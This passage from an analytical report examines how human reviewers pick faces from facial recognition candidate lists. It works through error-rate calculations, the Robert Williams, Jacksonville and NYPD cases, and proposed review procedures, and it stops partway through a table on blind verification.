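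That benefit depends on the software giving a correct answer to the reviewer's question. A system comparing two faces can report that they are the same person or different people, but a ranked list with no threshold has no way to indicate that nobody on it matches. A reviewer who has learned to trust a very accurate matching system may also trust the top-ranked face, which is always the wrong person on a match-absent list. The experiments with pairs make this a reasonable worry, but they do not measure how often it happens.

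### Position on the page

A picture's position can influence choices even when the pictures aren't ranked. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the astronomical images most similar to a reference image. In all three phases, they tended to choose images placed closer to the reference on the web page. They also favoured the first image in the row. The effect was statistically significant but small, and made little difference to the project's results.

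People have far more practice with faces than with galaxies and nebulae, but the finding suggests a simple reason for a small bias on candidate lists. If the screen shows the probe beside the first candidate, that face is the easiest to compare with it. Moving the probe to the centre of the screen, or showing it next to each candidate in turn, should then reduce the bias.

The claim that people pick the top-ranked face too often is still an inference. It rests on studies of fingerprint examiners, studies of people judging single pairs, and the higher similarity ratings in the Towson experiment. The one test that counted choices between faces with different scores and positions found no preference for the top face. Reviewers can also pass over the top face. In the Robert Williams case, for example, the analyst chose the candidate ranked ninth. No face experiment seems to have changed rank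 alone, as the fingerprint study did.

Researchers could answer part of the question with existing data. By the estimates given earlier, participants in the second experiment of the 2015 passport study made around 3,700 false alarms on shuffled lists. If layout had no effect, each of the eight screen positions would have received about 12.5% of them. A clear excess in the first position would show that people favour whatever they see first. Researchers could then repeat the task with the same shuffled faces and add false rank numbers. Any further shift towards the face marked "1" would measure how much reviewers defer to the software.

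## What reviewer errors do to the accuracy of a whole search

When a reviewer picks a face from a candidate list, an investigator gets a name. How reliable that name is depends on the reviewer's skill, whether the person being searched for was in the gallery, and whether the software listed the true match. A short calculation combines these three factors.

### From searches to selections

The calculation needs five rates. The round numbers are close to what untrained people achieved with the passport lists.

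| Symbol | Meaning | Round number |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Chance that the person is in the gallery | 50% |
| *D* | Chance that the list contains the true match, if the person is in the gallery | 90% |
| *H* | Hits, as a share of match-present lists | 50% |
| *M* | Misidentifications, as a share of match-present lists | 20% |
| *F* | False alarms, as a share of match-absent lists | 50% |

In 1,000 searches at these rates, the person searched for is in the gallery 500 times, and the software lists that person 450 times. Reviewers choose the right face from 225 of those lists, choose a lookalike from 90, and answer "nobody" for the other 135.

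The remaining 550 lists are match-absent. Fifty come from searches in which the software failed to list someone who was in the gallery, and 500 come from searches for people who were not in it. Reviewers choose a stranger from half of the 550 lists, which adds 275 wrong selections.

Investigators therefore receive 590 names, and 365 of them, or 62%, are wrong. In symbols:

correct selections = *g* × *D* × *H*

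wrong selections = *g* × *D* × *M* + (1 − *g* × *D*) × *F*

share of selections that are wrong = wrong selections ÷ (correct selections + wrong selections)

The reviewers in this example are still useful. When they pick a face, it is right 38% of the time, compared with about 6% for a face picked at random from one of these lists of eight. But an investigator who treats a reviewer's pick as probably correct will be wrong more often than not.

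The 365 errors are 62% of all selections but only 37% of all searches, so it matters which total a report divides by. White and colleagues gave Parliament an example in 2021 from two evaluations of live face recognition in London, in which software compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police calculated a false positive rate of 0.1% by dividing the errors by the number of people who walked past the camera, while the University of Essex calculated a rate of 80% by dividing them by the number of faces the software flagged. The share of names that are wrong is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to act on a name.

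### The passport reviewers' error rates

In 2015 experiments by White and colleagues, untrained people had an estimated hit rate of 51% and false alarm rate of 56%. The estimates were 49% and 53% for review staff, and 67% and 29% for facial examiners.

The misidentification rate is less certain. White's 40% figure for wrong choices could mean that untrained people chose the wrong face on either 24% or 40% of the lists that included the right one. The same range is used here for review staff. Examiners' misidentification rate was about 20 percentage points lower, which puts it between 4% and 20%.

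The next table keeps *g* at 50% and *D* at 90%.

| Reviewers | Right names per 1,000 searches | Wrong names per 1,000 searches | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 230 | 420 to 490 | 64% to 68% |
| Passport review staff | 220 | 400 to 470 | 64% to 68% |
| Facial examiners | 300 | 180 to 250 | 37% to 45% |

Replacing review staff with examiners would produce over a third more correct names and about half as many wrong ones. Both figures are rough because the experiment included only seven examiners.

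Super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for faces, also make these errors. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven of them scored 76% on the passport list test, well above the students' 46% but not significantly above the examiners' 69%. If half of the lists were match-present and the super-recognisers had no bias towards or away from choosing a face, their hit rate was 76% and their false alarm rate 24%. Between 28% and 41% of the names they supplied would then be wrong, depending on how many of their other errors were misidentifications.

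Easier lists give better results. Naser and colleagues quote an earlier experiment with arrays of ten faces in which people had a hit rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 23%. At those rates, between 24% and 31% of names would be wrong. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the hit rate was 71% and the false alarm rate was 37%, which would make between 39% and 51% of names wrong. So even with the same gallery and software, the estimated share of wrong names can range from about a quarter to about two-thirds, depending on which experiment the error rates come from.

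### When few of the people are in the gallery

All of these results assume that half of the people searched for are in the gallery. The next table changes only that assumption. The first three columns of results use the round numbers, and the last uses the examiners' rates with a misidentification rate of 12%, the middle of their range.

| Chance that the person is in the gallery | Right names per 1,000 searches | Wrong names per 1,000 searches | Share wrong | Share wrong with examiners |
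|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 405 | 257 | 39% | 22% |
| 50% | 225 | 365 | 62% | 41% |
| 10% | 45 | 473 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.25% (1 in 400) | 1 | 499 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Reviewer skill is the same in every row. When 10% of lists contain the match, even examiners would give four or five wrong names for every right one, because false alarms from the lists without the match far outnumber hits from the lists with it.

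The bottom row is calculated using the reported rate of passport fraud, but it is a poor forecast of real work. An officer who checked 60 lists a day with a false alarm rate of 53% would flag about 32 honest applicants daily and catch a fraudster about once in 15 working days. A passport office could hardly run like that, so officers at work are probably much more reluctant to choose a face than they were in the experiment. They probably also find fewer of the true matches, both because of this reluctance and because people overlook rare targets.

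The formula also gives the false alarm rate that reviewers would have to reach. For at least half of the names to be right,

*F* ≤ *g* × *D* × (*H* − *M*) ÷ (1 − *g* × *D*)

With the round numbers for the other rates, *F* can be at most 25% when half of the people are in the gallery, 3% when a tenth are, and about one list in 1,500 at the passport fraud rate. The true limits are lower, because a reviewer who became that strict would also make fewer hits.

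### Should benchmark accuracy be halved?

White and colleagues allowed for human error more simply. Their participants were wrong on about one list in two, so they proposed halving algorithms' benchmark scores. They wrote that human performance was "potentially reducing benchmark estimates by 50% in operational settings". This would lower the score of the algorithm in their study from about 90% to about 45%.

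A benchmark score of this kind measures how often the software lists people who are in the gallery. Multiplying this score by the reviewers' hit rate gives the share of those people the whole search identifies, because the hit rate is based only on match-present lists. Overall accuracy is the wrong multiplier because it also includes correct rejections, which come from match-absent lists and identify nobody.

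| Reviewer | Overall accuracy | Hit rate | 90% × overall accuracy | 90% × hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48% | 51% | 43% | 46% |
| Passport review staff | 48% | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| Facial examiners | 69% | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Always answers "nobody" | 50% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Always chooses a face, and makes 60% hits | 30% | 60% | 27% | 54% |

The two methods nearly agree for the people in the experiment, but only because each group happened to be about as good at finding true matches as at rejecting match-absent lists. The two invented reviewers at the bottom of the table are not equally good at both, so overall accuracy gives badly wrong answers for them. Halving is also too severe for the examiners, whose hit rate was about two-thirds.

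Multiplying by the hit rate may give too low a figure. The lists in the experiment included some true matches that the software would have failed to return, and photographs that are hard for software are probably hard for people too. In the extreme case, reviewers would have found none of those matches, and review staff would then find 49% of the people in the gallery instead of 44%. Neither figure is exact, because the benchmark used police photographs of adults, while the reviewers saw passport photographs that included children.

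A more serious objection is that a halved score does not measure wrong selections. Suppose that two reviewers both make 50% hits with software that lists 90% of true matches, and that half of the people searched for are in the gallery. Both reviewers find 45% of the people in the gallery, so halving the benchmark gives them the same score. One reviewer makes no misidentifications and makes false alarms on 5% of match-absent lists, so 11% of the names that reviewer selects are wrong. The other makes 40% misidentifications and 90% false alarms, so 75% of the names that reviewer selects are wrong.

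Reviewers both add errors to a search and correct some of the software's. By the 2015 estimates, review staff discarded about half of the true matches, but they also correctly chose no one from almost half of the lists that didn't contain the person being searched for. A single accuracy score cannot represent both effects.

### Why benchmarks leave the reviewer out

Algorithm tests use a false positive identification rate for people outside the gallery and a false negative identification rate for people in it. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* defines the false negative rate as the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the true match falls outside the top *R* candidates or fails to pass the threshold, so it equals 1 − *D*. NIST (2021) describes *R* as the number of candidates examined, and classes searches with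 a threshold of zero as "investigation". But nobody examines the candidates in the benchmark. A search counts as successful if the true match is among the first *R* candidates, as though a reviewer would always recognise it.

The false positive identification rate matters to the formula when an agency sets a threshold, because the reviewer cannot make a false alarm on an empty list. If only 1% of searches for people outside the gallery return any candidates, as at one threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the reviewer would see five lists in 500 such searches. The reviewer could then make at most five false alarms, compared with 250 in the example with no threshold.

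Without a threshold, improving the software makes a selection only slightly more reliable. If the algorithm in the round-number example listed every true match, *D* would rise from 90% to 100%, but the share of wrong names would fall only from 62% to 58%. Most of the wrong names come from searches for people who are not in the gallery, and better ranking cannot correct those errors.

Even that small gain depends on reviewers' error rates staying the same, but reviewers did worse with newer algorithms and with longer lists in the experiments that Argueta and colleagues describe. The product of *D* from this year's benchmark and *H* from a 2015 experiment is therefore not a reliable description of a current system. Both rates have to come from the same software, settings and photographs.

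Testing standards have the same gap. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the main international series for biometric tests, ISO/IEC 19795, concentrates on the algorithm. Some parts cover the attendants who help operate a system, but not the people who review its results. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for forensic practitioners, defines the job of reviewing candidate lists, but its guidance covers procedures, not the performance of the whole system.

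Time is one practical obstacle. Software can run a million benchmark searches unattended, but people would need about 2,800 hours to review the results at the students' pace of ten seconds a list. The findings would also apply only to reviewers like those who took part.

### What a test of the whole system would record

In their 2020 workshop report, White and colleagues define a face identification system as an organisation's complete process for reaching a decision. A test of that process would score the reviewer's final answer. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) applies the benchmark terms to this answer. Selecting the wrong person is a false positive, and failing to select someone who is in the gallery is a false negative. A misidentification counts as both.

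An agency would need probes of people whose identity it already knows, some in the gallery and some not. For each search, it would record whether the true match was listed, at what rank, and which face the reviewer chose, if any. These records would give *D*, *H*, *M* and *F* separately, so the agency could tell whether missed matches were due to the software or the reviewers. White and colleagues recommend using images of the same quality as in real work, and having non-matches occur as often. In their 2021 evidence, they add that agencies should run such tests in-house, with their own images and procedures, and make specialist staff accountable for the whole system.

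White and colleagues suggested in 2015 that employers could add known matches to the lists that staff review in their ordinary work. This would measure hits and misidentifications. To measure false alarms, employers would also have to add probes of people they knew were not in the gallery, since in ordinary casework nobody can be sure that a list contains no match.

The test would have to be large. If reviewers made no false alarms on 100 match-absent lists, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, half of the names are wrong when one person in ten is in the gallery.

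In 2021, White and colleagues told Parliament that assessments of complete systems were rare and had no accepted method. Trials of live face recognition had not reported how accurate the human operators were.

### The missing numbers for police searches

None of the five rates is well established for ordinary police searches. The chance that the person is in the gallery varies with the crime and the database. A gallery of past arrests may hold most of the people wanted for one type of offence and few of those wanted for another. Police usually learn whether someone was in the gallery only if they solve the case by other means.

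Benchmarks measure *D* on photographs that are mostly better than police stills. White and colleagues add that benchmark galleries are often much smaller than the databases police search, and that developers know in advance what kinds of images to prepare for. *D* also depends on the length of the list, which varies between police systems. The reviewers' rates come from passport staff working with passport photographs, or from untrained people in experiments. These rates may be quite different for a detective with a blurred still and a suspect in mind.

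A police force can easily count how often its reviewers select someone, but this figure reveals little about accuracy. Two invented forces both select someone in about 20% of searches:

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that contain the true match | 30% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 50% |
| Misidentification rate | 0% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 18% |
| Searches that end in a selection | 20% | 20% |
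| Share of selections that are wrong | 10% | 88% |

The 2% match rate reported for police searches in Scotland is a little more informative if it counts every selection by a reviewer. In that case, at most 2% of searches could have produced a false alarm, far below the rates in any of the experiments, although most of the selections could still be wrong. If the figure counts only matches that passed later checks, reviewers may have chosen many more strangers at first. To find out which is true, the police would have to record every selection and what the investigation later found.

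## What police cases and audits show

Police forces rarely count their reviewers' mistakes, so most of the evidence about real searches comes from lawsuits and official audits. The most detailed account of a wrong selection is from the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for a theft from a Shinola store. He sued, and the examiner who had picked his photograph had to explain under oath how she chose it.

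### The search that returned Robert Williams

The theft happened in October 2018. An investigator at a loss-prevention firm sent Detroit police a still from the store's security camera, according to Criminal Legal News. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police compared the still with about 49 million photographs, including those on the state's driving licences.

Jennifer Coulson, the State Police examiner who ran the search, described it in *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams. Detroit police sent her three pictures. She selected one, cropped out the other people and changed nothing else. She had been in the job for about a year. She had received in-house training and had taken one-time courses in comparing facial features, given by the FBI and a private company.

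The system ran three searches with the same picture. Two used Michigan's own database, with algorithms from the Japanese company NEC and the Colorado company Rank One Computing.

| Search | Photographs returned | Williams's position |
|---|---|---|
| NEC algorithm, Michigan database | 243 | Not on the list |
| Rank One Computing algorithm, Michigan database | 243 | 9th |
| FBI national system | None | None |

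The Michigan searches always returned either 243 photographs or none. In a database of 49 million, the photograph the software ranked ninth is among the closest 1 in 5.4 million by its measure, and the 243rd is among the closest 1 in 200,000. With a shadowed still, though, some of those photographs may have scored highly for reasons that had little to do with the face.

Coulson testified that she did not usually examine all 243 candidates. She looked at about the first 25 if the probe image was very clear, because the person was usually among them, and up to about 150 if it was poor. She couldn't remember how many she had examined in this case, or whether she had kept looking after reaching Williams.

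Argueta and colleagues compared the Michigan list of 243 with the lists of 10, 50 and 100 in Heyer's experiments. The 243 is the number of faces the software returned, which may differ from the number the examiner saw. If Coulson followed her usual practice for poor probes, she compared up to 300 faces across the two lists. If each judgement were independent, a reviewer who wrongly accepted one lookalike in 1,000 would have about a 26% chance of accepting at least one of 300.

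### Why the ninth face

Coulson passed over eight higher-ranked photographs, so she did not simply defer to the software. She knew that the list ran from most to least similar, but she testified that she did not look at the scores directly below the photographs.

She chose Williams for his features, listing their placement, his ears, nose, nostrils, lips, cheeks and facial hair, and the distance between the inner corners of his eyes. She said she "loved the tip of his nose". The lawyer had asked only about similarities, so her answer doesn't show that she ignored differences. But a list of similarities is weak evidence of a match when the software has already searched millions of photographs for faces that resemble the probe, because most candidates near the top should share several features with it.

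The ranking may still have influenced her choice, because her stopping rule meant she always looked at the high-ranked faces but never reached the lowest-ranked ones. The face she chose was ranked ninth, which is within even the shorter of the two ranges she usually checked.

The other results gave some reason to doubt that Williams was the thief. Coulson knew that Williams was missing from the NEC list and did nothing with that information. Suppose, with invented figures, that NEC's algorithm would have listed the thief 80% of the time if his photograph was in the database, and would have listed an innocent lookalike chosen from the other company's list 40% of the time. Williams's absence would then cut the odds that he was the thief to a third of what they were (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

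His absence from the list could not rule him out, because when the probe is poor, a true match can rank low on one list and be missing from another, as Grother found when he searched for himself.

Michigan's database held expired driving licences as well as current ones, so Coulson could have compared the still with other photographs of Williams. If he had been the thief, those should also have resembled it. She did not recall looking for any, and no protocol required it. She also didn't check whether the photograph at rank nine was from his current licence. Williams told NPR, in an interview carried by WGCU (2020), that when detectives later showed him a picture of himself, he recognised it as his previous licence.

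### What the second reviewer saw

Coulson emailed her choice to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, for peer review, and Yankowski agreed with it. But Coulson had sent only the investigative lead report, as was normal practice, without either list of 243 faces or her notes on the comparison.

Yankowski was therefore comparing only two photographs. From the report alone, she could not compare Williams with the eight faces ranked above him or learn that the NEC search had not returned him. The comparison was also hard, because an algorithm and then an examiner had selected Williams for his resemblance to the probe. Whatever had convinced the first reviewer could easily convince the second, so their two approvals were weaker evidence than two independent judgements.

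The State Police then sent the report to Detroit as an investigative lead. Detroit police did not contact Coulson about it afterwards. Four months later, detectives put Williams's licence photograph in a lineup and showed it to a store security guard. According to the complaint quoted by Good Morning America, the guard had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. Police held Williams for 30 hours, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges for insufficient evidence.

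### Three failures behind a wrong name

In Williams's case, the computer returned 486 photographs, an examiner chose one of them, and detectives built a case on her choice. Williams recalled a detective saying, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too," which leaves out what the examiner and detectives did. Three different failures can lead to the arrest of the wrong person, but news reports often describe the whole process as a false match by the software.

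| Failure | What happens | Evidence needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The right person is not on the list, because the gallery has no photograph of them or the software ranks it too low | The full list and the person's true identity |
| Selection | The reviewer chooses a lookalike | The reviewer's choice and the person's true identity |
| Investigation | Police treat the choice as proof, or overlook evidence against it | The case file and any application for a warrant |

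The Williams case certainly involved the second failure. Coulson's choice was a false alarm if the thief was on neither list, and a misidentification if he was on the list she chose from. Her testimony doesn't show which error she made, because it doesn't establish who the thief was.

Much of the lawsuit concerns the third failure. The suit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. A wrong selection does not have to lead to an arrest if the investigator looks for evidence that could rule the person out.

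Police also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, even though evidence against the match was easy to see. Argueta and colleagues report that a search returned an old booking photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a lineup that used a different old picture. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy.

### The Jacksonville arrests

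In autumn 2026, reports of wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, drew attention to the same problem. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, called "Nick", whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) argues that police treated candidate results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated them independently.

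A little investigation might have cleared Jalil Richardson. Atlanta Black Star reported that someone used a fake Georgia identity card to sell a stolen car for $30,000 in a Jacksonville supermarket car park in April 2025. Police arrested Richardson, who lived in North Carolina. He spent about a month in jail there and 50 more days in jail in Jacksonville.

Prosecutors dropped the charges after Richardson produced time sheets showing that he was at work in North Carolina when someone stole the vehicle, according to Common Dreams. He said nobody had contacted him to check whether he had been in Florida. The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators". That could be true of the office's general practice without accurately describing this case.

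Robert Dillon's 2024 arrest illustrates a different problem, the wording of the search result. Police accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. They had searched a database with a grainy image, and it flagged him as a "93% match", according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

A similarity score is not a probability, but a detective could easily read a score of 93% as a 93% chance that Dillon was the right man. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police used the result to get a warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

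These cases are good evidence that investigations failed, but much weaker evidence of how people chose the wrong face. "The database flagged him" could describe a man ranked first whom an officer accepted at a glance, or one ranked 40th whom an examiner picked after an hour's work. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the statewide system that police used in Dillon's case, and Common Dreams reported that the same system had a role in the wrongful arrest of Beau Burgess in 2025. The two errors may still have different causes, because a different person may have reviewed each list.

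### The audit of New York's searches

An audit can cover searches that never led to a lawsuit. On 17 November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation published an audit of how the city's police department (NYPD) uses facial recognition. It found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

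The NYPD requires a second team member to examine a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. The supervisor's review did not happen in about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

The number of searches this affected is unclear. That article attributes about 26,000 analyses in 2025 to the Facial Identification Section, which handles detectives' requests, and says about 8,700 had no supervisor review. But 8,700 is a third of 26,000, so that figure is right only if the Intelligence Division ran all the analyses. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier, attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. The accounts conflict, so the proportion is safer to use than the total.

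A search without approval also doesn't imply a wrong selection, because many searches end without a match, leaving no name to approve, and many of the unreviewed selections may have been correct. Reviewed selections can also be wrong, as in the Williams case, where the wrong photograph passed a peer review. To learn how much supervisors help, an auditor would need to know how often they reject a reviewer's choice and how often those rejections are correct.

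The audit also found a problem with the probes, because investigators had reportedly used public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, against department policy. In such a search, the software ranks candidates by their resemblance to the celebrity, so someone else can rank above the suspect even if the suspect is in the gallery. The reviewer has no photograph of the suspect in the search to correct the mistake.

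The audit's report includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society, a group of public defence lawyers, about the arrest of Trevis Williams in a public lewdness case in April 2025. Williams told a reporter that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he was 6 feet 2. An officer can consider height, which a face search cannot take into account. Police held Williams for two days, and the case continued even after his lawyers presented evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

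### Why the field error rate is unknown

The Legal Aid Society has counted seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over five years. At the 2025 rate of 26,000 searches a year, that would be about one wrongful arrest for every 19,000 searches. This figure is low, but it is almost no help in estimating how often reviewers choose the wrong face.

The seven wrongful arrests that lawyers heard about could have resulted from either a low or a high error rate. The NYPD received 9,850 search requests in 2019 and found 2,510 "possible matches", or about 25%, according to official statistics in a 2020 Verge article reposted by TechYes. If that proportion had stayed the same, 130,000 searches over five years would have produced about 32,500 names. There would have been 325 errors if 1% of those names were wrong, and 19,500 if 60% were wrong.

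The 25% figure suggests that New York's reviewers behave differently from the passport review staff, who chose somebody from about half of the lists that did not include the right person. New York's reviewers may be more cautious, or they may have received many photographs too poor to search. The official count may also leave out choices that a second reviewer rejected.

Most wrong selections would leave no public record. A detective who finds that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime drops the lead, and the candidate may never hear about it. Reviewers also may not document their decisions in full. Coulson wrote up her comparisons only when they produced a lead, so if she rejected the right face, Michigan's files would not contain her reasons.

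If the crime remained unsolved, even a complete case file would not show whether the right face was chosen. A conviction doesn't prove the choice was right either, because the court could have relied on the same mistaken identification. The wrongful arrests that become public tend to involve people with unusually clear evidence of innocence, such as Richardson's time sheets, which someone who was home alone on the night of a crime would not have.

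Police departments could collect better figures, but the NYPD seems to have stopped doing so. According to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, released records show that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of face recognition in 2015 after finding error rates too high, but kept using the technology. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* explains that city inspectors had earlier been unable to audit the search process because of how agencies made requests and altered the submitted images.

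### How real searches differ from the experiments

Without field error rates, the experiments are the best available evidence of how often reviewers choose the wrong face. The Williams search differed from the 2015 passport experiment in nearly every condition that could affect the result.

| Condition | Passport staff experiment | Williams search |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Passport photograph | Cropped security-camera still with shadows |
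| Faces returned | 8 | 243 from each of two algorithms |
| Order | Shuffled | Ranked, with scores visible |
| Chance that the right person was listed | 50% | Unknown |
| Second opinion | None | A colleague who saw only the chosen face |

The poor image and long lists should make errors more likely. Extra time could reduce them, since the passport staff had only 18 seconds to check eight faces. Coulson had trouble saying how long a review took her, but she described comparing each candidate's eyes, nose, mouth, ears and facial hair. At a minute per face, 150 candidates would take two and a half hours. A reviewer with other requests waiting would be under pressure to spend much less time on most candidates.

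Knowledge of the case could reduce or increase errors. A reviewer who learns that a candidate was in another state can rule out a convincing lookalike, but one who learns of a candidate's similar past offence may be more likely to choose that candidate, as participants in the Towson experiment were.

Michigan's arrangement offered some protection from this, because Coulson's only contact with Detroit police about the crime was their email and request form. Detectives who review their own lists may already have a suspect in mind.

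## Changes to the list and the review procedure

In the Williams case, the second reviewer saw only one of the 486 photographs that the Michigan searches had returned. Sending her both full lists would have taken little effort and let her pick someone else instead of just agreeing or disagreeing. Many proposed changes to candidate lists are about as simple, but researchers have tested few of them on face lists. Most of the evidence comes from fingerprints, eyewitness lineups and single pairs of faces.

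### Thresholds that allow an empty list

A threshold mainly prevents false alarms, because a reviewer can't choose a stranger from an empty list. But it also excludes some true matches whose scores fall below it.

The round numbers used earlier for whole searches illustrate the trade-off. Without a threshold, 1,000 searches produced 225 right names and 365 wrong ones. Suppose a threshold empties nine in ten match-absent lists and lowers the share of true matches listed from 90% to 85%. Reviewers would supply about 213 right names and 114 wrong ones, so the share of wrong names would fall from 62% to 35%.

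The lookalikes that pass a threshold are the most convincing, so reviewers may do worse on the lists that remain. But even if they chose somebody from 80% of the remaining match-absent lists, instead of 50%, only 38% of the names would be wrong.

Software tests cover thousands of searches with thresholds, but the evidence on reviewers comes from studies in which they compared pairs of faces. A direct test would give two similar groups of reviewers candidate lists from the same searches, with a threshold applied for only one group.

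White and colleagues advise agencies to choose the threshold by studying scores from their own searches, because a vendor can offer only general guidance. Passports last longer than staff cards, for example, so two passport photographs of the same person may be further apart in time and score lower. Even within one passport office, first applications and renewals may need different thresholds.

They also suggest considering separate thresholds for different demographic groups, because a single threshold produces different error rates for each group. This is easier for a passport office, which knows an applicant's age and sex, than for a detective, who may have to guess them from a blurred still.

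Because a strict threshold returns almost nothing for a very poor probe, an agency could use a threshold for clear probes and a short, fixed-length list for poor ones.

### Shorter lists and lists in stages

Limiting the length of the list reduces false alarms and can also help reviewers find the true match when it is there. Experiments on face lists by Heyer and colleagues support this directly, since reviewers did worse on both counts with 100 faces than with shorter lists. However, a shorter list leaves out any true match ranked below the cutoff.

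Showing the list in stages might recover some of those matches. The software would display ten faces, and the reviewer would have to record that none of them matched before seeing the next ten. If the true match is usually near the top, most successful reviews would end at the first stage. The software could also lock the earlier faces, so that a reviewer who reaches the end of the list can't go back and guess.

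If the list contains no true match, though, a careful reviewer would go through every stage and see as many lookalikes as on a long list. The agency would need a stopping rule, such as allowing a second stage only when the probe image is poor and the case is serious.

Staging in this form is only a proposal. The nearest evidence comes from Naser and colleagues, whose results varied with how many of the 50 faces appeared on screen at once, so layout is worth testing.

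### Shuffled order and hidden information

Shuffling the faces and removing their rank numbers would prevent reviewers from favouring candidates because of their rank. It should reduce wrong choices near the top of the list and missed matches near the bottom. Stewart and Kukucka recommend it for face searches in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, and note that some fingerprint examiners want the same for fingerprint searches.

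The support for shuffling candidate lists comes mainly from the fingerprint study in which errors varied with a candidate's position in the list. White and colleagues shuffled every list in their 2015 passport experiments, so they had no ranked lists for comparison.

Shuffling doesn't change how much the candidates resemble the probe, so the closest lookalike remains just as convincing. It also hides which face the software ranked first, which is strong evidence when the gallery almost certainly contains the person. And a reviewer who stops early becomes more likely to miss a true match that the software ranked highly. Coulson, the Michigan examiner, looked at up to about 150 of 243 photographs when the probe was poor. If the software had shuffled them and she had stopped at 150, she would have had a 38% chance of never reaching a true match, even one it had ranked first. Shuffling therefore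 suits lists short enough for the reviewer to examine every face.

Hiding similarity scores can also remove useful information, because a very high score can be good evidence that the person is in the gallery. The benefit of hiding them is uncertain, since false scores in the Towson experiment changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they chose.

Stewart and Kukucka offer a compromise in which the reviewer records a decision before seeing the scores and may then change it, as long as the record shows the change. They accept that this would not necessarily prevent bias. But an auditor could see when a reviewer had rejected a face and then accepted it after seeing a score of 98.

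The evidence for hiding personal details is better. A candidate's supposed criminal record changed people's choices in the Towson experiment. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

Details such as height or the dates of a prison sentence can rule out a wrong candidate, so the police shouldn't ignore them. A detective can check them after the reviewer has judged the face. If the reviewer has already counted a candidate's criminal record and the detective counts it again, one fact looks like two pieces of evidence.

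### Comparing each candidate before choosing

Reviewers who see all the faces together may simply choose the one most like the probe. Judging each candidate separately should make that less likely and so reduce false alarms. Stewart and Kukucka take the idea from research on eyewitness lineups. Reviewers who become warier of lookalikes will probably also reject some true matches, which would reduce hits.

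The method also takes time. At a minute per face, a passport officer with 60 lists of eight faces would need eight hours for the comparisons alone. The method is more practical for police searches, or for the few lists that pass a threshold.

White and colleagues suggest keeping the algorithm's score but hiding it from the reviewer. The software would present a short list in random order, the reviewer would rate each face's similarity to the probe, and the system would combine the ratings with the scores. They report that averaging the judgements of a forensic examiner and a leading algorithm raised accuracy by 5% compared with either alone, but say nobody had tested the approach in operational tasks.

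If the person being searched for is not on the list, the combined rating will still put a stranger first. The system would need a minimum rating below which it reports no match.

In the closest test on face lists, by Balsdon and colleagues, students first rated each candidate separately. They did better than the untrained people in the 2015 experiments, but their task was also easier in other ways, so the separate ratings may not explain the difference.

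An explicit "nobody matches" button is easy to add, and an interface without one pushes reviewers towards a false alarm whenever the right person isn't on the list. The button isn't enough by itself, since 74% of the Towson participants chose a stranger although "none of them" was available. Stewart and Kukucka would add a reminder that the person may not be on the list, another idea from eyewitness research. If an agency knows that only about one list in ten contains the right person, telling reviewers that figure might work better than a general warning, though it could also make them miss more true matches. Recording every "nobody" answer would at least allow those decisions to be audited.

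White and colleagues told Parliament that selecting reviewers by testing their face-matching ability helps more than training them. They added that commercial training courses are often ineffective, even when trainees rate them highly.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first choice

In blind verification, a second reviewer examines the same list without knowing whom the first one chose. The agency passes on a name only if both choose the same face. This is meant to reduce false alarms and misidentifications, but it takes staff time and loses some hits.

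Much depends on the lookalikes. With the same round numbers, each reviewer sees 450 match-present and 550 match-absent lists of eight faces in 1,000 searches, and wrongly chooses someone from half of the match-absent lists. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, both will choose somebody from a quarter of the match-absent lists, or about 138.

The number of false alarms then depends on whether they choose the same stranger. If their wrong choices are spread evenly over the eight faces, they will agree on one in eight of those 138 lists, producing about 17 false alarms. If every wrong choice on a list is the same lookalike, all 138 will be false alarms. The table also includes misidentifications, calculated in the same way.

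| Arrangement | Right names | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 225 | 365 | 62% |
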